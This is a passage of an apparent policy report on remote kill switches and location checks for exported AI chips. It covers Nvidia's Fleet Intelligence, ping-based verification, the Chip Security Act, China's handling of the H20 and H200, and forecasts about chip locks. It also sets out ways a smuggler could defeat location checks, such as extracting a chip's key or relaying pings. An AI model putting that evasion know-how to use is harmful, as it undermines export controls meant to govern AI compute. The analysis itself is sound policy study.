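If the company counts only the computing it would lose, this 2% annual risk hardly changes the choice. If a full year's work from the foreign chip counts as 1 and any cut-off comes at the start of a year, the expected output over five years is 0.98 + 0.98^2 + 0.98^3 + 0.98^4 + 0.98^5, or about 4.71 instead of 5. That is 94% of the full amount, so the domestic chip is better only if it runs at more than 94% of the foreign chip's speed. A domestic chip half as fast would break even only if the risk were about 22% a year.

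But a sudden cut-off usually does further damage. A bank, for example, may be unable to serve its customers while it looks for replacements. If that damage is worth ten years of the chip's output, the company should subtract 9.6% of 10, or 0.96, from the 4.71. The foreign chip is then worth 3.75, and a domestic chip with 75% of its speed is just as good.

| Chance of a cut-off each year | Chance over five years | Break-even speed, counting lost computing only | Break-even speed, with further damage worth ten years' output |
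|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 97% | 87% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 94% | 75% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 86% | 41% |

Nobody can say whether the true figure is 1% or 5%, and the results in the last column depend heavily on it. The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, but the real risk would be close to zero in good times and jump in a crisis, when the buyer most needs the chips. A government has reason to assume more damage than any single company would, because a supplier could disable every chip in the country on the same day. Buyers can also combine imported and domestic chips. A company that runs its essential work on a few domestic chips gives up little speed and avoids most of the further damage.

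### Building a substitute

India's satellite navigation system is the usual example of a product that a country built for itself after a refusal. In 1999 Indian troops were fighting to push Pakistani forces off mountain ridges near Kargil, in Kashmir. Indian newspapers have often reported that India asked the United States for precise GPS data for the area and was refused.

The evidence that the United States refused India's request for GPS data during the Kargil conflict is thin. Most of the accounts appeared years later and do not name anyone who made or received the request, and neither government is known to have published a record of it. Some versions say that India wanted the data to find Pakistani positions, which makes little sense because a GPS receiver only works out its own position. If there was a refusal, it probably concerned the encrypted military signal, which Washington shares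 only with approved partners. The United States was also deliberately degrading the civilian signal worldwide until May 2000, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. There is no good evidence that it switched GPS off over Kargil, and Indian pilots reportedly used commercial receivers during the campaign.

Even so, Indian commentators regularly cite the story as a reason for NavIC, the regional navigation system that the government approved in 2006 and began launching in 2013. NavIC includes an encrypted signal for authorised users such as the armed forces, which directly addresses the Kargil complaint. But Europe and China were building navigation systems in the same years, and India would probably have wanted one even without Kargil. NavIC also depended on foreign parts. Its first satellites carried Swiss atomic clocks, several of which failed, and in 2025 only four of the 11 satellites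 India had launched were providing positions.

European governments began looking harder for alternatives to Starlink after the reported threat to Ukraine in February 2025. The obvious candidate was Eutelsat, whose OneWeb network has more than 600 satellites in low orbit. Eutelsat's share price more than tripled in early March. By April Germany was paying for Eutelsat's service in Ukraine, but the company had fewer than a thousand terminals there, compared with the 50,000 or more that Ukraine had received from Starlink. France then led a capital increase of about €1.5 billion that made the French state the largest shareholder.

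The European Union signed the contract for its own constellation, IRIS², in December 2024, before the threat, though the threat made the project look more urgent. The EU plans to have about 290 satellites, at a cost of €10.6 billion, with full service around the end of the decade. OneWeb, Europe's main alternative to Musk's satellites, has had its own trouble with a foreign supplier. In 2022 Russia refused to launch a batch of OneWeb satellites unless Britain sold its stake in the company, and OneWeb turned to Musk's SpaceX for some of the later launches.

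### Limiting the maker's access by law

A country that cannot quickly replace foreign equipment can still restrict the manufacturer's control over it. In November 2024, a few days before Deye's inverters stopped working in American homes, Lithuania's parliament voted to stop Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kilowatts. The ban applied to new plants from May 2025, and owners of existing plants had another year to comply. They could keep their Chinese inverters as long as the manufacturer could not control them from abroad.

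Lithuania acted on suspicion, as no Chinese maker is known to have shut down a power plant there. The law costs little compared with replacing the equipment, and it addresses the most direct danger, a command from China to many large plants at once. It offers less protection against a rule already written into an inverter's software, because such a rule could take effect without any command, as may have happened with Deye. Plants also still need updates from the manufacturer. The law's size threshold excludes household systems, which are individually small but could disturb the grid if thousands stopped together.

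### Asking the supplier for a promise

In April 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised European customers that the company would go to court to fight any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Microsoft said it would write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could keep services running if it lost in court. About two weeks later, news came out that the International Criminal Court's prosecutor had lost his email account.

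Microsoft's promise to sue helps the customer, because a judge can suspend an order while the case is heard. But it doesn't commit Microsoft to keep serving the customer, and Microsoft could hardly make that commitment. Under the American emergency-powers law behind the sanctions on the prosecutor, companies can't be held liable in court for complying in good faith. A European judge might ignore that provision and award damages, but the money would arrive perhaps years later and wouldn't restore the customer's email.

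In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French data to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened. He was speaking about data, but an American company is in much the same position when the US government orders it to stop a service.

A supplier can reassure buyers further by giving up some control. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. EU residents run it, some of them have access to a copy of the source code, and Amazon says the cloud can keep working if cut off from the rest of the world. If those claims hold, an order from Washington could not switch the service off overnight. But Amazon still owns the business and could have to stop sending it new software, in which case European customers would gradually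 lose support.

### Fighter orders after the F-35 rumour

Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, expressed the fear most clearly, in March 2025. His country needed to replace its F-16s, and the air force wanted F-35s, though Portugal had not ordered any. Melo said that Portugal could not ignore America's recent behaviour in NATO, and he worried that Washington might limit the jets' use, maintenance or supply of spare parts.

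In the same month Canada's new prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of a plan to buy 88 F-35s, of which Canada had committed to pay for only the first 16. Trump was then imposing tariffs on Canada and talking about annexing it, which gave it reason to reconsider depending on American weapons. Price and jobs mattered too. In June Canada's auditor general reported that the estimated cost had risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion, and the Swedish company Saab was offering to build its Gripen fighter in Canada.

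Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 and said it would choose between European aircraft. Industrial policy can explain this decision without any fear of a cut-off. The government had promised to spend most of an increase in its defence budget in Europe, and Spanish factories help build the Eurofighter. Switzerland's dispute with Washington over the F-35 that year was about the price, which the Swiss had thought was fixed.

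Denmark is good evidence that buyers are not abandoning the F-35 en masse. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, said in March 2025 that he regretted his part in choosing the jet. Trump was demanding that Denmark hand over Greenland, so Danes had more reason to worry than most buyers. In October the government announced that it would buy 16 more F-35s. Denmark already had the pilots, bases and trained mechanics, and another type of fighter would have taken years to bring into service.

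### China summons Nvidia

The fear of a switch has probably affected AI chips most in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened AI chip sold to Chinese customers. The CAC said that, according to American AI experts, "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia's chips had matured (China Daily, 2025). Its statement did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20, and the public evidence does not confirm the allegation. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors (Fortune, 2025).

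Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) identifies two US proposals as the CAC's main reason for summoning Nvidia. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring the idea. Nvidia therefore had to defend a chip that was already on sale, even though Congress had not passed the requirement.

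Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location verification does not need a kill switch or a backdoor. The article adds that the difference matters little to Nvidia, which sees both worries as the same lack of trust among its overseas customers. It also reports an argument against the bill that tracked chips could drive foreign buyers to Chinese competitors such as Huawei. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers outside China would have lost a lot by switching.

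The summons had little legal force. According to Geopolitechs, a summons is not normally a penalty, and the provisions most likely to apply cap fines at 500,000 yuan. A full cybersecurity review is far more serious. In May 2023 the CAC ruled that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, had failed one. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of Micron.

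With Nvidia, the authorities relied on informal pressure. Notebookcheck reports that this began before the summons, when the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, within a week of 15 July, to halt new H20 orders on security grounds. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August firms had received notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government or national security work. In September the regulator told companies to stop testing another Nvidia processor, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

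The Chinese government then issued guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. It was unclear whether this applied nationwide.

Security may not have been China's main motive. On 15 July, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best AI chip. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that regulators found his remarks "insulting" and stepped up their efforts to promote Chinese chips. The rule for state-funded data centres also covered AMD and Intel, although the summons concerned only Nvidia. However, the August notices were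 strictest about government work, as would be expected if the government was worried about backdoors.

### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has roughly six times the performance of the H20. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at around $27,000 each, according to The Standard. But in January 2026 Chinese customs told its agents that the chips were not permitted, and officials told technology companies not to buy them unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons.

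Aaj TV's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that by May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but none had received one. According to Lokmat Times, Lutnick told senators that Beijing was holding back its companies to keep their investment "focused on their own domestic industry". He had an interest in playing down Chinese fears of American chips, but TrendForce, summarising Reuters, also says Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. It adds that both governments had security concerns, so Beijing was not the only obstacle.

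Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, but regulators wanted each company to keep most of its allowance off the mainland. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for permission to enter the mainland (republished by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

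On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, which would be about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each. Washington had approved far more, with American export records listing licences for over 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

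The restrictions are weak evidence of how much Beijing fears a shutdown. In July officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models. This could be a precaution, because a shutdown during inference stops a service that people are using, while one during training delays the next model. Industrial policy would explain it equally well, because Chinese chips lag furthest behind in training. Keeping chips in Hong Kong is harder to explain as protection against a remote lock, because the lock would work just as well there.

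Chinese companies seem much less worried than their government. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, with a total list price of over $35 billion. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Others were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules bar all Chinese companies from importing. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion.

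People who pay such prices either think a shutdown is very unlikely or expect to earn their money back before it happens. Unlike Beijing, they don't have to plan for every chip in the country stopping at once.

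## How much remote control do AI chips have at the end of 2026?

The public evidence suggests that nobody can remotely switch off AI chips that have already been sold. Anyone in China who pays three times last year's price for an Nvidia server is relying on that. Nvidia is starting to check where some of its customers' chips are, but it says the chips contain no kill switch, and no outsider is known to have found one. Congress may soon require location checks on exported AI chips, though the bill under discussion would not require anyone to build in a way to disable them.

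### From a denial to a requirement

In August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia rejected any built-in control that could disable its GPUs, the processors it sells for AI, without the user's consent. It did not object to monitoring software if customers knew about it and agreed to it.

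Four months later, in December 2025, Nvidia announced software of that kind, which it described as an optional service that customers would install themselves and that could not change how a chip worked. Nvidia added that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology". That claim covers only hardware, and a program running on the server can help to locate a chip that has no tracker inside it.

The service went on general release in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, and it is free. An owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads how much power the chips draw, how hot and busy they are, what errors they produce, and which drivers and firmware they run. It sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the owner can see them on a dashboard. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code, so customers can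 check whether it accepts commands.

On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations only, the service also performs attestation, a check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a certificate it carries, and a server at Nvidia compares the result with the expected values. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, gets only the monitoring.

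In May Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as a maintenance tool, but by November it was using it for export control. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress that week about China's access to its chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and message travel times to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites.

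The tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, Nvidia told Martin. By comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The company will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that a new head of compliance will answer to both Huang and the board.

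If a neocloud deletes the agent, its chips should keep working. Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped and would likely withdraw support for the chips. It could also refuse to sell the company more. The new rule applies only to neoclouds, so it doesn't require a smuggler who buys chips while posing as, say, a university or an engineering firm to install the agent.

### What a timed signal can prove

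The most widely discussed way to locate a chip is ping-based location verification. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds a delay.

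Suppose that a company says its chips are in Singapore, but has moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The round trip between a landmark in Singapore and the chips would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. A determined smuggler might build a chain of radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but the round trip would still take at least 17 milliseconds. If the landmark gets its answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip that signed it cannot be in Shenzhen.

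A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a chip in Singapore behind a congested network. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The test can therefore clear an honest owner but only raise suspicion about a dishonest one, which someone then has to check in person.

This asymmetry also makes the method hard to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concluded that timing checks would be harder to falsify than GPS, though much less precise. IAPS thought a software-only version would be feasible in the near future and relatively cheap.

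Precision depends on having a landmark nearby. A landmark can place a chip within 50 miles (80 km) if the chip's reply arrives in about 0.8 milliseconds, and within 20 miles if it arrives in about 0.3. That includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimated distance. A landmark in Singapore is enough to show that a chip there has not gone to China, but a data centre in northern Vietnam, 100 km from the Chinese border, would need a landmark very close by.

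The method also works only if the chip alone can sign the reply. If a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward each message to Shenzhen, the extra distance adds a detectable delay. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's key, the computer in Singapore can sign the replies itself, and the landmark receives valid replies without the extra delay. This is a more sophisticated version of the QR-code trick that could defeat the Taiwanese machine-tool lock.

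In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead, and their method matched chips correctly up to 100% of the time in small tests. Much larger tests are needed to show whether that accuracy holds across hundreds of thousands of chips as they age.

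### What CSET found

The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways of locating a chip. An inspector can visit it, the owner can send it to an inspector or show it on video, the seller can track it in inventory software, or the chip can report its position through GPS, its network connections or a timed ping.

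Only visits and pings were judged accurate, resistant to cheating, verifiable by outsiders and possible to repeat often. The other methods were judged too easy to cheat, and some were also too inaccurate or too hard to verify.

To compare the cost of inspections and pings, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The ranking is fairly secure because it does not depend on one guess about the amount of smuggling. But it only compares value for money, and a cheap method can rank first while still missing many chips.

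Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and Feldgoise said it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling remains hidden. The true total would be twice the known total if 50% is hidden, and ten times if 90% is.

CSET estimated that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. It judged that a ping system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", a less optimistic view than the earlier one from IAPS. The system would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise said these added costs might deter some smuggling but that nobody could know how much. CSET supports the idea only cautiously and says the system's serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

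A location check doesn't reveal who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every check will still correctly place the chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, addressed this separately in November 2026 with new rules on remote access. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

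CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose their own method at first, then decide after a trial period whether to impose one. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that standard, because Nvidia runs it and so checks on its own customers. A company that finds a smuggler among its buyers loses revenue and may have to explain to the government how the chips got there.

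### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

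Huizenga then offered a revised text for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every exported AI data-centre chip. The mechanism does not have to be in the chip, because a company could comply through regular audits at the customer's site, statements from a trusted American firm that it still controls the chips, or pings. Commerce could set different rules for different countries and waive them if they harmed American competitiveness too much.

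The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), the text that Cotton introduced, is shorter and stricter.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after the law takes effect | One year after |
| What exporters must provide | Location verification on every covered chip | Any approved means of showing that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country |
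| Kill switches and geofences | No mention | The law does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Later study | Due within one year; covers ways to check what chips are computing and to alter the function of smuggled ones | Due within two years, then yearly for three more; covers ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use |
| If Commerce finds a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it within two years | It may require it within two years |

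The Senate's study is the closest either text comes to a lock. It covers "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include slowing a chip down or stopping it altogether. The House text drops that phrase but still directs officials to examine any method they think appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which is broad enough to include a lock.

The House text doesn't ban kill switches. It says only that nobody may read the law as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Another clause preserves the powers Commerce already has under export-control law. The text therefore doesn't stop Commerce from demanding a kill switch under another power, or Nvidia from adding one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy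 group, overstates the clause when it says that the law "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

The House bill also allows long delays. If it took effect in December 2026, exporters might not need basic checks until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until late 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to these delays and notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows the date could bring chips back for the audit or move incriminating equipment out beforehand.

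In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia itself may be more confident. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that company representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But less than three weeks later Nvidia announced location checks for its neocloud customers, which makes Foster's claim easier to believe.

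The Congressional Budget Office expected the cost to companies to stay below its threshold for flagging expensive mandates (CBO 2026). Some exporters might even gain. The House text asks Commerce whether it could relax export rules for chips that carry a mechanism, much as Japan's trade ministry does for machine tools with relocation detectors. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved.

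The Act was still not law in early December 2026. In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduced a news report that the Act would go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. The version in that package may differ from Cotton's original text. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's was still a committee text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

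On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), the head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the pending measures as much as a 65% chance of passing. That is one campaigner's guess, and it isn't tied to specific measures.

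### What a lock would need

Location verification could become a geofence if a chip slowed down or stopped whenever it failed the check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* says that mature methods can already restrict where a chip works. Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia describes it, can't restrict a chip because its agent only reads data. Nvidia would have to add a function to the chip's firmware or driver, and customers would have to install it.

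In 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a software limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. The episode shows that Nvidia can make a chip perform badly at one kind of work, and that a software limit can easily fail even without an attack by a hostile state.

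A direct remote lock is the simplest design to describe and probably the easiest to evade. The chip would need firmware that shut it down on receiving a signed command, but its owner could block the command by taking the chip offline. To counter this, the designers would have to make the chip stop working after some time without contact, which would make the lock work much like an expiring licence.

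A January 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, proposed such a licence for AI chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. RAND also described chips that would communicate only with an approved set of other chips. A smuggler could still use these chips individually but could not connect thousands of them to train a large model. In the same month, the Center for a New American Security proposed a related design in which users would also report data about their processing to the manufacturer.

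Blackwell chips already have some of the parts needed for an expiring licence. Each chip can prove its identity and show that its firmware is genuine, so an issuer could make a licence key that works on only one chip. The chip would also need either a meter that counts its computing or a clock that its owner can't set back, and protected memory that keeps the count when the power is off. Its firmware would have to stop or slow the chip when the licence ran out, and the chip would need a way to reject older firmware that doesn't do this. Nvidia has not said that its chips have such a licensing system.

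An update could add basic remote control to today's chips, but smugglers would not install it. Controls installed at the factory would be harder to remove. Resisting a state with a laboratory would probably require new hardware to protect the meter and the keys, and chips take years to design. The House text says that the law does not direct Commerce to order hardware changes for location verification.

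Licences would also need to be very reliable. If a million chips renewed every month and one renewal in a thousand failed, a thousand lawful chips would stop each month. A large training run can use many thousands of chips, and losing a few can interrupt the whole job. A failed renewal deprives an honest owner of computing they have paid for, whereas a failed location check leads to an inquiry.

### The argument over security

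Nvidia mainly objects that a kill switch built for the US government would work for anyone who learned to operate it. In August 2025 the company called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It pointed out that its GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and compared installing the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

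One precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while giving the government a way to listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip's system for government access in 1994, and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center fears that attackers could exploit a remote lock to disable American chips everywhere, and that a flaw in location checks might reveal where governments and armies keep their computers.

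CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper comparison does not fit location verification. Clipper needed special hardware and exposed private conversations, whereas a ping could run on existing chips after a software update and would reveal a chip's position only to within about 50 miles. It could not reveal what the chip was computing or stop it from working. The group adds that Nvidia's customers already send the company far more revealing data about temperature and power use. Sites with no internet connection could rely on audits instead.

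This convincingly answers the claim that a location check is a kill switch, but it is less convincing on privacy. CAIS Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they had a problem to report, but both the House and Senate texts let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Some foreign governments will dislike having their data centres in an American register, even if nobody can use it to switch anything off.

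The supporters' reply does not address Nvidia's objection to locks, because they are not defending locks. Nvidia has the stronger case on locks, but it overstates how much chips with locks would differ from the ones it sells now. Whoever holds the keys that sign Nvidia's firmware could already do great damage with a malicious update, but only if customers installed it. A remote lock has to work against the owner's wishes, so a thief who stole its key could stop chips without waiting for anyone to accept an update. A licence system would have a different weakness, because an attacker who took the issuing servers offline could idle lawful chips as their licences ran out, without stealing a key.

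## What do the precedents predict about the use of controls in AI chips?

Nobody is known to have remotely locked an AI chip that a customer had bought, so forecasts about chip locks have to rely on cases involving other equipment. Where the evidence column has two entries, the evidence that the equipment stopped working is stronger than the evidence that someone ordered the stoppage.

| Case | Means | Who ordered it | Target | Evidence | Speed | Result |
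|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitopol harvesters, 2022 | Remote lock | Probably the dealer | Looters | Unnamed source | By the next start | Some would not start; later fate unknown |
| Starlink around Kherson, 2022 | Coverage cut by area | Reportedly Musk | Ukrainian troops | Outages observed; order from unnamed sources | At once | Drones and artillery disrupted |
| Starlink, February 2026 | Allowlist | Ukraine, through SpaceX | Russian troops | Observed | Overnight, after days of registration | Fewer long-range drones, then false registrations |
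| Starshield, October 2026 | Speed limit | Reportedly someone in the White House | Ukrainian strike drones | Limit observed; order from unnamed sources | At once | Drones lost; limit lifted, then reimposed |
| HIMARS launchers, 2022 | Limit set before delivery | United States | Ukraine | Unnamed officials | Before first use | Ukraine fired the long-range missile after US policy changed |
| Japanese machine tools | Relocation detector | Makers, encouraged by Japan | Anyone who moves a machine without approval | Observed, with few public records | When the machine moves | Stops some machines; no effect on one that stays put |
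| ASML machines in Taiwan | Remote shut-off | Nobody so far | A Chinese occupier | Unnamed sources | Unknown | Never used |
| F-35 | Alleged kill switch | Nobody | US allies | Suspicion | None known | No switch shown; real dependence on US support |
| Airliners and mobile networks in Russia, 2022 | Withdrawal of support | Western governments and suppliers | Russian companies | Observed | Months to years | Most kept working |
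| Deye inverters, 2024 | Lock, perhaps triggered by location | Probably Deye | American owners of unofficial imports | Stoppages observed; cause disputed | Without warning | Some inverters stopped |
| Prosecutor's email, 2025 | Closed account | Microsoft or the court, after US sanctions | The ICC's chief prosecutor | Loss reported by court staff; who closed it disputed | Within about three months | He moved to a Swiss provider |
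| Nayara's office software, 2025 | Suspended accounts | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | An Indian refiner | Observed | Within ten days | Restored after Nayara went to court |

These cases suggest six forecasts, which all assume that some exported chips do get a remote lock or an expiring licence. Some forecasts are much better supported than others, and their percentages are rough judgements.

### The first targets will be thieves and smugglers

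A lock aimed at criminals is the easiest kind to justify, and the case for one has become stronger. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia's chips inside (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) says that a switch built directly into the chip would make governance much more robust against theft and diversion.

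The locked harvesters, the relocation detectors and the Starlink allowlist all fit this forecast, because each targeted people who had no permission to use the equipment. Smugglers also have little chance of winning sympathy, because a company that was never allowed to own the chips can hardly complain publicly when they stop working.

The main contrary evidence comes from commercial uses. Lenders were locking solar lamps and cars long before anyone proposed locking AI chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on its processors. The first AI chip disabled for lack of a licence might therefore belong to a customer who hasn't paid. Starlink also provides some contrary evidence, because the first known restrictions during the war in Ukraine hurt Ukrainians whom SpaceX had agreed to serve.

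Excluding billing disputes, there is perhaps an 85% chance that the first confirmed lock on a chip abroad will involve a stolen or smuggled chip. This forecast covers only chips that users hold themselves, not those they rent through the cloud, because a government can already cut off a tenant in a cloud data centre without a lock.

### The lock will acquire other uses

Fitting a control to thousands of machines is slow and expensive, but once it is installed, using it for a new purpose may require only a decision. Machine-tool makers adopted relocation detectors to stop illegal exports, and some then used them to recover machines from customers who were behind on their leases. SpaceX limited the speed of terminals to stop Russian drones in February 2026, and a similar limit affected Ukrainian drones eight months later. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from a maintenance aid to an anti-smuggling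 requirement within about six months.

Some proposed chip controls are designed to make such changes easier. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) suggested that firmware updates could give exported chips an early form of operating licence, linked to the terms of their export licence. According to Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, CNAS also imagined changing export rules "through a simple software update". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents adjustability as an advantage because nobody yet knows which risks from AI will prove most realistic. That is reasonable engineering, but a buyer who accepts an adjustable control cannot know what it will be used for in three years.

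*The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* argues that controls justified by national security might end up mainly protecting intellectual property for commercial reasons. The Deye dispute, apparently about who could sell inverters in the United States, shows how this could happen.

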